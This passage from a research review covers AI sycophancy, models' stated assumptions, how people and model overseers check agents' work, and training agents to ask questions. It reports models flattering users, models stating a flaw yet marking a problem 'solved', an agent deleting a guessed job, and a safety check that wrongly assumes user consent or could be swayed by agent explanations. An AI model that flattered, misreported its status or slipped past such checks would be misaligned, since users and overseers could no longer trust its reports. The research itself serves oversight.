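People who describe an argument with a friend and ask "Am I in the wrong?" don't usually say whether they want comfort or an honest opinion. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied what models assume when users leave this out. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

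The researchers asked models about the user in two ways. In the open version, a model gave its three most likely descriptions of the user, with a probability for each. In the structured version, it scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether they wanted emotional support, wanted information or were in the right. One set of prompts came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and included only posts by people who had behaved badly. The phrase "seeking validation" appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's open answers about these posts and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

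To find out whether these answers corresponded to anything inside a model, Cheng and colleagues trained probes, which are simple formulas that predict a score from a model's internal activity. They averaged the activity over the words of the prompt to get a list of numbers, h, and fitted

predicted score = v · h + b

Here v gives a weight to each number in h, and b is a constant. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support.

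The researchers also tested the probes by changing one assumption stated in the prompt. They added either "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" or the opposite instruction to 300 prompts, and did the same for the other dimensions. The predicted scores differed in the expected direction for all but two of the 63 probes. Both instructions contain the words "emotional support", so the difference cannot come from those words alone.

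### What happened when the internal signal changed

The set of weights v also defines a direction in which to push the model's internal activity. While Llama wrote its reply, the researchers added a multiple of v to that activity:

new activity = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants validation" generally made replies more validating and less direct, and weakening them had the opposite effect. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and made the model slightly less likely to accept a flawed premise.

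This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation between scores and flattery, because the researchers changed the activity themselves and the replies changed with it. But it doesn't establish that the model had formed the assumption it reported. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the direction could capture a related feature of the language or act through an unidentified cause. For example, it might track how distressed a message sounds, which could raise the reported score for emotional support and make replies more comforting without any separate assumption about what the user wants.

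Many of the probes also learned from a different model's answers. A probe that predicts GPT-4o's scores from Llama's activity shows that this activity contains similar information about the prompt, but it can't show that Llama's report is faithful. Llama 70B's scores did produce the most accurate probes for its own activity, but the 8-billion-parameter version's scores were too poor to be useful even for probing that version's own activity.

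Cheng and colleagues expected that strengthening the direction labelled as the assumption that a user wanted objectivity would make the model more direct, but it made replies more evasive. They suggest that a less objective model may be more opinionated and therefore blunter. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual questions, perhaps because it can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

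Asking a model about its assumptions can change its answer. When models scored the user before replying, their replies could become more sycophantic than usual. An overseer who wants to know what a model normally assumes would therefore do better to ask in a separate run.

Even if the model did use a listed assumption, the assumption can be wrong about the user. In a related survey, people judged messages that indirectly asked for reassurance. They expected the writer to want emotional support or encouragement 94% of the time if the message was to a person, but 58% if they imagined sending it to an AI system. A model that learned from conversations between people may have picked up an assumption that fits messages to a friend better than messages to an assistant.

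### When the request contradicts itself

A model can answer an incomplete request by assuming one of the several situations that fit it. No situation fits a contradictory request, so to answer one, the model has to ignore or change something the user said, and that choice is a new assumption.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, tested this with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had a valid version and a version made impossible by changing one value or premise. In one pair, a loaded beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. The loads should lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading in the valid version agrees with this, but in the impossible version it is 2.84 mm downward.

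Fourteen models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and were not warned that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang sorted the replies that failed to reject an impossible problem into three groups. In "noted" replies, the model stated the flaw but still reported the problem as solved. In "misjudged" replies, it made a relevant check but drew the wrong conclusion. In "unexamined" replies, it neither stated the flaw nor made a relevant check. The table gives results for seven models on the 30 impossible problems.

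| Model | Rejected | Noted | Misjudged | Unexamined or no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 11 |

Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 impossible problems, but stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of them, they answered a corrected version of the problem. Eight of those 11 concerned the beam, and the study could check whether the model had used the repair it stated in these eight. The valid version of the beam problem differs only in the gauge reading, so a model that ignores the faulty gauge should get the valid version's answers. All eight replies gave those answers.

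Opus 4.8 was less consistent. In five of its eight noted replies, it correctly pointed out the contradiction but then gave numbers for the impossible situation anyway, such as the bending moment left in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse. Stating the flaw had no visible effect on the answer in these replies.

Each reply ended with a block of structured data for software to read. Six of the 11 repairs appeared in that block's "reason" field, and the other five appeared only in the surrounding text. A program that checked only the status would have found "solved" in every case. Whether an overseer counts an assumption as stated can therefore depend on which part of the reply they read.

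A model can also report the correct status for the wrong reason. The small model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the impossible problems, but each time it cited only the difficulty of the calculation. It also rejected 14 of the 30 valid problems. The other 13 models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

These rates don't apply directly to missing information. A separate set of 20 simpler pairs included missing data as one of five kinds of defect, but its results pool all five. On that set, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 23 of 60 flawed problems, and they stated the flaw in only 11 of those 23 replies. The sorting of failures into three groups is also approximate, because AI models did it and no engineer checked the labels.

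The options for the final status had a large effect on how often models rejected impossible problems. In a later run, the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems with this format, compared with 12 with the original format during the same period. Opus 4.8 rejected 30, up from 9. But Opus 4.8 solved 19 of the valid problems, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29.

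Opus 5's score of 12 was surprising because it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the same problems in three earlier runs with the original format. The prompts and the reported model name hadn't changed. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had altered the model or whether its behaviour varies more between runs than the first three suggested.

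## What reviewers do with a list of assumptions

Even a complete and faithful list of assumptions improves oversight only if its readers catch the wrong entries, which q represented in the earlier cost model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring this. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before.

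In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked the results in its ordinary interface, which shows its plan and actions next to screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. The aquarium has separate prices for Washington residents, and the request left out where the family lived. The agent assumed they lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption, one because the agent brought it up and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

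Ten of the 12 attempts at this task ended in a wrong answer, even though the researchers accepted the agent's defaults unless a participant had asked for something else. In the most common mistake, the agent couldn't find the price of the child's ticket and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three participants noticed.

The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. On the aquarium's site, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, the agent consistently assumed that the user was not a resident. It consistently assumed the opposite on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page. Someone who had learned the agent's default on one site and expected the same on the other would have been wrong.

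Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added items to a restaurant order after seeing the menu, and one accepted five out of six recipes as "probably good enough". An assumption can therefore be wrong when the agent makes it but harmless by the time someone reviews it, or the reverse.

### Three ways to summarise an agent's work

The second study tested three kinds of summary that might make such assumptions easier to see. Participants judged finished answers, about two-thirds of which were wrong. Eight participants had also taken part in the first study. One summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a short text linking each claim to a screenshot. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum membership didn't need to cover guests.

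| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 |
| Text with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 |

Participants did best with the specification, but they also spent about a third longer on each answer. Each summary came with its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier to judge. Two participants used the listed assumptions to find errors.

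Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process looked reasonable. Participants recognized wrong answers least often with the flowchart, which made the process most prominent. An agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly or make a wrong assumption.

### Judging answers with and without the list

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification and recruited 12 new participants. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary interface and four with the new one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web. The counts in the second and third rows of the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and average ratings.

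| Result | Ordinary interface | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain of four percentage points amounts to two judgments out of 48, and both were right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary interface. Participants caught the same number of wrong answers with and without the list. They caught them faster with the list, but were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted.

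With so few people, these differences are all uncertain. The paper reports them as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For accuracy, g was 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made judgments moderately worse or much better. The interval for speed also included zero. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, g was 0.85, but the interval started at 0.01. That calculation also treated the 22 judgments as independent, although they came from only 12 people.

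Besides listing assumptions, the new interface highlighted parts of the agent's record, linked them to websites, and put a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross beside each requirement. The researchers made these marks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A wrong answer could therefore come with a column of ticks, and the researchers suspect that this contributed to the false confidence. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that the steps, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense.

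The experiment may have understated the value of the assumptions. Each task had one official answer, so participants had little reason to object to a reasonable assumption that didn't suit them. Three participants disagreed with assumptions on the list and would have changed them in their own work. Half of the participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study. Many also repeated the task themselves in the browser, which they might not do for a real purchase.

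The cost model assumed that nobody catches a wrong guess unless the language model states it. In this study, people caught 54% of wrong answers with or without the list. This suggests that a list's value depends on how much it raises the catch rate, though 54% isn't a direct estimate of q, because some of the answers were wrong for reasons other than an assumption.

### Why more text can raise or lower overreliance

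Overreliance means accepting a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments that help explain why extra text sometimes fails to reduce it. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people rely on AI less blindly when an explanation makes checking easier, but accept the output when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs which forced people to think before accepting advice reduced overreliance. However, people preferred the less demanding designs, although they made worse decisions with them.

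Some invented numbers show how the same list could have either effect. Suppose that a check always finds an error, and that a user makes the check if

chance that the answer is wrong × minutes lost if it is > minutes needed to check

She thinks there is a 20% chance that the aquarium calculation is wrong, and a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes, so checking would save her 6 minutes on average. If she has to read the agent's whole record, which takes 10 minutes, she won't bother. If a list shows that the agent assumed she lives outside Washington, she can check that in 2 minutes, so she does. But if the list also has a dozen green ticks, she may put the chance of an error at only 5%. A check would then save her 1.5 minutes on average, so she skips even the 2-minute one.

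The wording of an entry could matter for the same reason. "The agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it" makes an error seem more likely and points to where it might be, while "Child's price included", with a tick, makes an error seem less likely. In the second study, one participant preferred the specification because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, whereas the other two summaries conveyed unwarranted confidence in the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues didn't test the effect of expressed uncertainty separately.

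The length of the list can also affect trust. When the final interface listed few assumptions or none, two participants suspected that it had missed some. That suspicion is useful if the list is incomplete, but a longer list would remove it even if the added entries were not the important ones.

### Deciding before the agent starts

Aporia, the programming assistant described earlier, settles decisions with the programmer before it writes code. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, 14 people spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both tools used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tasks were to add features, such as rules about who can see each paper, to a website that manages conference papers.

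Aporia shows five yes/no questions at a time, such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?", with arguments for both answers. It adds each chosen answer to an editable list and turns it into tests, which it runs when it writes the feature.

After each task, participants described the rules in their code from memory, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did. On average, 4.7% of the rules people described were wrong after using Aporia, compared with 12.1% after using Claude Code. People described about 11 rules with Aporia and 10 with Claude Code, so this is roughly half an error per person instead of 1.3. In one error, a participant wrote that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the code let them open the paper's PDF.

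Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code, but rated the mental demand about the same (2.50 on average with Aporia and 2.43 with Claude Code). With only 14 people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in workload. Participants who were confident in their Aporia code before describing it usually still were afterwards, whereas with Claude Code, confidence before and after had little relation. Several people noticed only while filling in the survey that they had never thought about some part of the design.

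The closest measure of silent assumptions is the number of rules that were in the code but missing from the programmer's description. For example, one participant's code listed reviewers alphabetically, but the participant didn't mention any order. Participants averaged 1.7 such rules with Aporia and 2.6 with Claude Code, but this difference could be due to chance.

Deciding beforehand is a different task from reading a list afterwards. A programmer who answers Aporia's question supplies the missing fact, so the agent doesn't have to guess and nobody has to catch a wrong guess later. AssumptionMiner, described earlier, extracts assumptions from finished code, so the model has already chosen and the programmer has to find a reason to object. Deciding first helps only with the questions the assistant asks.

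The Aporia result also has two possible explanations. Programmers may have understood their code better because they had made the decisions. Or Aporia's tests may have made the code match their decisions more often, so that they could describe it correctly by repeating what they had asked for. Programmers probably didn't learn much from the tests directly, since 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with them. The programmers made much more use of the short list of decisions, which they could skim.

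People can answer a question without thinking about it. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions. The same person added a rule to exclude reviewers who had mentored or funded an author, although the website held no data about mentoring or funding. In the smart lock experiment described earlier, people who had answered questions accepted more faulty answers afterwards. The Aporia study can't show whether the same happens to programmers, because the researchers didn't plant errors in the code to see who would catch them.

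### Editing assumptions during the work

Someone who disagrees with an assumption needs a way to change it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared assumptions that people could edit with ones they could only read. Eighteen people who regularly analysed data did two tasks with each of three tools, all built on GPT-4 Turbo.

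All three tools listed the model's assumptions. Users of the baseline tool couldn't edit the list, so they had to write another prompt to change anything. The second tool let them edit the assumptions for the whole task before it wrote any code, and the third did this for one step at a time. The researchers chose tasks that every tool got wrong in all ten trial runs. For example, when asked for the top-rated products by Nivea, the model overlooked products sold under Nivea's sub-brands.

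People felt more in control with the editable tools and found it easier to check and correct the analysis. One participant said that fixed assumptions made them "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But their results with the editable tools were not clearly better. In 36 attempts with each tool, people declared the task finished while an error remained 13 times with fixed assumptions, 10 times with the tool that covered the whole task and 8 times with the step-by-step tool. Chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 60% of the time. Average completion times ranged from nine to eleven minutes, and the tool with fixed assumptions was slightly faster than the others.

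The participants knew their job was to find the model's mistakes, and they could read its assumptions in every condition. They still missed at least one error in 31 of the 108 attempts. People who aren't expecting mistakes would probably miss more.

Sabouri and colleagues tested a spreadsheet agent called PISTA. Before it starts, PISTA lists decisions that the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses at each step, explains it, and lets the user change it before the next one. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them at the end.

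Participants completed 53% of the subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the other version. They found 2.12 problems per session with PISTA, compared with 1.75 with the other version, but this count includes problems that the tool pointed out. The paper doesn't report how many problems there were to find, so readers can't calculate what share participants caught.

PISTA had a clearer effect on understanding. When participants explained what the agent had done and why, they made 4.38 relevant points on average with PISTA and 2.94 without it. It is uncertain whether this improves oversight, because trust also rose. One participant trusted PISTA more, so felt less need to check its work thoroughly. Checking less is sensible if the agent has become more reliable, but PISTA's success rate was barely higher.

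### What each study isolates

The four groups of researchers compared different things, and each comparison changed several features at once.

| Study | Main comparison | What else differed | Main outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Assumptions listed after the work, or not listed | Requirements with ticks, highlights, extra links | Correct judgments of finished answers |
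| *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* | Decisions before the work, or an ordinary coding agent | Tests for each decision, a saved list of decisions | Accurate descriptions of the code |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | Editable or fixed assumptions | Editable code, side questions, work divided into parts | Errors left when people said they had finished |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Pausing at each step, or a summary at the end | Visible formulas, suggested edits, alternative versions | Subtasks completed |

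None of the four studies isolates the effect of showing someone a list of assumptions. Only Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a list with no list, but the people who saw the list also saw the ticks. In the study of editable assumptions, people saw the assumptions in every condition. The Aporia study found the clearest improvement, but in what people knew about their code rather than in how many errors they caught.

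An experiment that isolated the list would give everyone the same answers and evidence, and show the list to a random half. It would also need many more judgments. A standard formula for the number needed in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in a rate from a to b, is

n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

Detecting a rise from 54% to 70% in the share of wrong answers caught would require about 140 judgments of wrong answers per group, if the judgments were independent, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 24.

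### Approving commands one at a time

Coding agents often show people a single command and ask for permission to run it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts in Claude Code, and its newer *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. In addition, 62% of users had stopped seeing some of the prompts because they had either turned permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

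A high approval rate doesn't by itself show overreliance, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) rejected. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

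The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. But in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

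A permission prompt also doesn't list the agent's assumptions. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. As in the PocketOS deletion, the command alone wouldn't show that the agent had guessed. The user would know what to check if the prompt included a note that the agent had chosen the job by name, but someone approving their fiftieth prompt of the day might not read the note either.

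Users reject 39% of plans but 3% of commands. This may be because people exercise more judgment when an agent asks about a whole approach before the work starts. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, and a user who rejects one may only want a small change. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans people catch.

### When another model is the overseer

The overseer can also be a language model, which doesn't get tired after 50 prompts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether a detailed account of an assistant's work makes such overseers too trusting. Five models judged restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each request had several criteria, such as low prices, good food and good service, and half of the recommendations failed to meet one of them. The overseers always saw a customer review that revealed the failure.

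The researchers varied the account of how the assistant had reached its choice. The overseer saw no account, a four-step summary, a longer account that went through each criterion, or the longer account with an added claim that the assistant had double-checked the criterion in question. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each review was labeled with the restaurant's name.

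Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers rejected at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whichever account they saw, and in 98% of those cases they named the right problem. But some overseers also rejected more of the correct recommendations when they saw the detailed accounts. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations that the three open-weight models rejected.

| Overseer | No account | Account with a double-check | No account, reviews labelled | Account with a double-check, reviews labelled |
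|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58 | 96 | 25 | 65 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53 | 75 | 26 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 58 | 5 | 30 |

The two other overseers, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. Without labels, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 22% to 30% and Opus 4.7's from 26% to 37%, and neither rise was statistically clear.

Signal detection theory separates an overseer's ability to tell good work from bad (d′) from its general readiness to reject (c):

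d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejects, and F is the share of right answers it rejects. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. An overseer that rejects 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. One that rejects 98% of wrong answers and 50% of right ones also has a d′ of about 2, but its c is about −1. The second overseer catches more errors only because it is more inclined to reject any answer, right or wrong.

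In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the detailed accounts mostly changed c, the overseers' general tendency to accept or reject. Across reviews without labels, overseers rejected 39% of correct recommendations when they had no account and 60% when they had a detailed one, while the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero. For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, that means 7 fewer missed errors and 105 more false alarms. The detailed account is worth having only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm.

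When the reviews had no labels, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labeling the reviews eliminated this reason. In many of the remaining false alarms, overseers treated a criterion as broken because no review confirmed it. In two of the models, this happened more often when the account was more detailed. An overseer has more claims to confirm when an account says that everything was checked.

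A list of assumptions could have a similar effect, since each entry is another claim that the evidence may not settle. Nobody has tested this; the accounts in the experiment described steps, not assumptions. The task was also unusually favourable to the overseer because the evidence against a wrong recommendation was always visible. A silent assumption often concerns something only the user knows.

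Anthropic's automatic check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get an action approved. When it restored both, the check did worse on a set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted. The two experiments may differ because a review can prove that a restaurant is too expensive, while nothing in the agent's record can contradict a persuasive explanation of which job the user meant. But Anthropic restored the explanations and results at the same time, so either could have caused the drop.

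Even without that text, the check let through about nine of the 52 actions (17%). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but silently and wrongly assumed that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to a forced overwrite of the project's history.

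## Training and instructing models to ask or disclose

If a model asks instead of guessing, its overseer has fewer wrong assumptions to catch. But telling a model to ask more can make it ask indiscriminately. The system prompt described earlier made Qwen3.5-27B ask almost as often about complete requests as about vague ones. Training a model to ask at the right time requires a reward that distinguishes a good question from a lucky guess.

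Many rewards depend only on the final answer. Suppose a user wants the odd number t, between 0 and 23, for which t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a certain number, but forgets to give that number. If it is 23, the answer is 17. If it is 17, the answer is 5. When the user meant 23, four attempts might earn these rewards:

| What the model does | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing number | 17 | 1 |
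| Silently assumes 23, which appears elsewhere in the question | 17 | 1 |
| States that it is assuming 17 | 5 | 0 |
| Silently assumes 17 | 5 | 0 |

This reward encourages a lucky guess as much as a question. It also gives the model no reason to state an assumption, because a wrong answer earns nothing even if the model states the assumption behind it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) argues that coding benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they score whether the code passes and don't penalise a guess.

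Rewarding a model for every question it asks would encourage pointless questions. Rewarding questions for the information they reveal is better, but that information may not help with the task. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking when the user needs to arrive might help, but asking which airline they prefer would only reveal a preference that doesn't affect the choice.

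### How CLEAT values a question

The flight example comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, a training method that values a question by how much it improves the result:

value of a question = average result after asking − average result of proceeding

Here "proceeding" means letting the agent continue as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own. A question therefore gets credit only for what it adds. The method has five steps:

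1. A model lists up to six facts that might be missing, unless the task already provides a list of such facts.
2. The agent completes the task five times from the same point in the conversation, with the same hidden user goal. It proceeds normally twice, asks a question favoured by a small predictor twice, and asks a different question once.
3. The differences in average result train the predictor to estimate a question's value from the conversation alone.
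4. The same results train the agent to choose useful questions and to act on the answers.
5. The cycle repeats with the updated agent, because a question loses value if the agent learns to manage without it.

After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value, provided that value is above zero.

If the agent succeeds in one of its two normal attempts and in both attempts after asking, the question's measured value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A single measurement is very noisy. If the agent had a 50% chance of success whether or not it asked, two attempts of each kind would still give a nonzero value 62.5% of the time. The predictor is useful only if it learns from many such comparisons.

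The main CLEAT experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on tasks such as planning travel and handling requests with missing details. A larger Qwen model played the user. For the incomplete requests, the reward included a score for meeting the missing requirements as well as one for the final answer.

Asking questions also carried no penalty unless a benchmark imposed one. Having no penalty amounts to setting c to zero in the earlier cost model, so an agent trained this way has little reason to avoid asking the user questions that help only slightly.

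### Measuring when to ask

On IN3, a benchmark that mixes vague and complete instructions, the trained model asked questions about 85.6% of the vague ones and decided correctly whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. The first figure doesn't reflect needless questions, so a model that always asked would score 100%. The second depends on the mix of instructions. If 80 out of 100 were vague, a model that always asked would be right 80% of the time without ever recognising a complete instruction.

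Together, the two numbers put a lower limit on needless questions:

share of right decisions = v × a + (1 − v) × (1 − b)

Here v is the share of instructions that are vague, a is how often the model asks about those, and b is how often it asks about complete ones. The result is a weighted average of a and 1 − b. Since the result (83.95%) is below a (85.6%), 1 − b must be below 83.95%, so the model asked needless questions about more than 16% of the complete instructions. If 80% of the instructions were vague, b would be about 23%.

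This was still a large improvement over the same model before training, which made the right decision 65.74% of the time. Training it to imitate example conversations raised this to 77.47%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that compares the results of several attempts, raised it only to 66.05%, or 70.03% when the agent could choose from the same list of questions as CLEAT. CLEAT's comparison between asking and proceeding therefore seems to have contributed more than the list did.

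The trained model still made some lucky guesses. On another test of incomplete requests, it answered 48.37% of tasks correctly but resolved every missing point in only 34.87%, so in at least 13.5% of tasks it reached the right answer with something unresolved. The question about t comes from this test. CLEAT's model asked for the missing number, while models trained with two other methods assumed one and answered incorrectly.

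Training can also remove the need for a question. When asked for a program to average the data in a file, the untrained model assumed the user wanted the first column. In one attempt, the trained model instead wrote a program that lets the user name a column.

The evidence comes from simulated users, and on several tests the same model simulated the user and scored the results. Real users are harder to train on because the method requires restarting the same conversation several times with the same hidden goal.

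### Questioning a client before writing software

An agent must also understand the answers it gets and act on them. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork. The coding agent receives an incomplete request, questions a simulated client that has the full requirements, and decides when to stop asking. Another model checks whether each of the client's replies is accurate, complete and limited to what the agent asked about.

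The test then makes two copies of the agent's information. The agent uses one copy to build the software, which must pass every acceptance test. It uses the other to answer questions about what the client wants (512 questions across the tasks). These runs are separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could reveal a requirement the agent had missed.

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, scoring 87.5% on the questions and producing working software in 67 of the 100 tasks. The lowest scores were 71.8% on the questions and 39% on the software. The researchers also gave two of the cheaper models different access to the client's requirements. The table gives percentages.

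| Access to the client's requirements | GPT-5.6 Luna, questions | GPT-5.6 Luna, software | GLM-5.3 Flash, questions | GLM-5.3 Flash, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 41.4 | 6 | 35.1 | 5 |
| Can ask throughout coding | 59.0 | 26 | 50.9 | 13 |
| Must ask before coding | 71.8 | 49 | 73.2 | 39 |
| Full requirements from the start | 93.1 | 75 | 96.2 | 71 |

Asking helped a great deal, but the very low scores without it probably exaggerate the benefit. The acceptance tests require the software to use particular inputs and outputs, so an agent that couldn't ask about these might write sensible software that fails every test.

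Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could keep asking during coding. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that new answers became mixed up with assumptions the agents had already built into the code. Agents may also have started coding too early because they expected to ask later. The lower scores on the questions fit either explanation.

Even when agents had to ask first, they stopped too soon. In typical conversations, they finished asking with complete information about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average. When requirements had been fully disclosed, 2.8% to 6.4% of the agents' answers about them were still wrong.

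A correct description of a requirement didn't guarantee correct code. GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that badly formed historical data should cause an error, while an empty history should give empty results. But its program converted one kind of bad data into an empty list and returned empty results instead of raising an error. Such mismatches affected 6.1% to 7.8% of requirements, depending on the model. An overseer who approved Luna's description would still have needed to test the program.

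The results depend on good replies from the client. The checking model returned 561 of 4,418 draft replies for revision, and about 300 of those drafts were wrong. Revision corrected most of the wrong ones but introduced errors into about 16 correct ones. Real clients don't usually have someone checking their answers. The agents were also instructed to ask about important details, so the study measures how well they ask when told to, but shows little about how often they would ask unprompted.

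### An instruction for medical answers

The developers of KMed-31B, a medical model based on Google's Gemma 4, used a written instruction to produce some of its training examples. The instruction tells a model to ask focused questions when missing information could change the answer, to give useful guidance under explicit assumptions where possible, and not to invent facts about the patient. When the developers tried it on four models, all four scored higher on HealthBench Professional, the test of answers to clinicians described earlier, whether or not the scores were adjusted for length.

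The same instruction also tells models to check requests for mistakes, flag important problems separately, and keep essential qualifications even in a brief answer. Any of these requirements could have raised the scores. Testing the sentence about stating assumptions would require adding it alone and checking whether the answers stated more assumptions.

KMed-31B's score for seeking missing context on the hardest HealthBench conversations rose from 22.90 to 47.32 in the version that answers without written reasoning. However, the model had also gone through several rounds of reinforcement learning, and it wrote much longer answers. The length adjustment implies that they averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with 2,600 for the original Gemma model. Its overall score on these conversations rose by 18.9 points before the adjustment but only 6.8 points after it.

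In one of the developers' experiments, a model trained with a separate reward for each desirable feature of an answer wrote answers about twice as long as those of a model trained with a single overall rating. On the hardest conversations, it scored higher before adjusting for length (56.19 compared with 50.50) but far lower after (3.82 compared with 31.94). A model rewarded for every assumption it stated might likewise produce a list too long for anyone to read.

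### Rewarding an honest account of the answer

Another approach is to train the disclosure separately from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this, tested on GPT-5 Thinking. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a "confession" with three parts:

- the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have satisfied
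- an assessment of whether it satisfied each one
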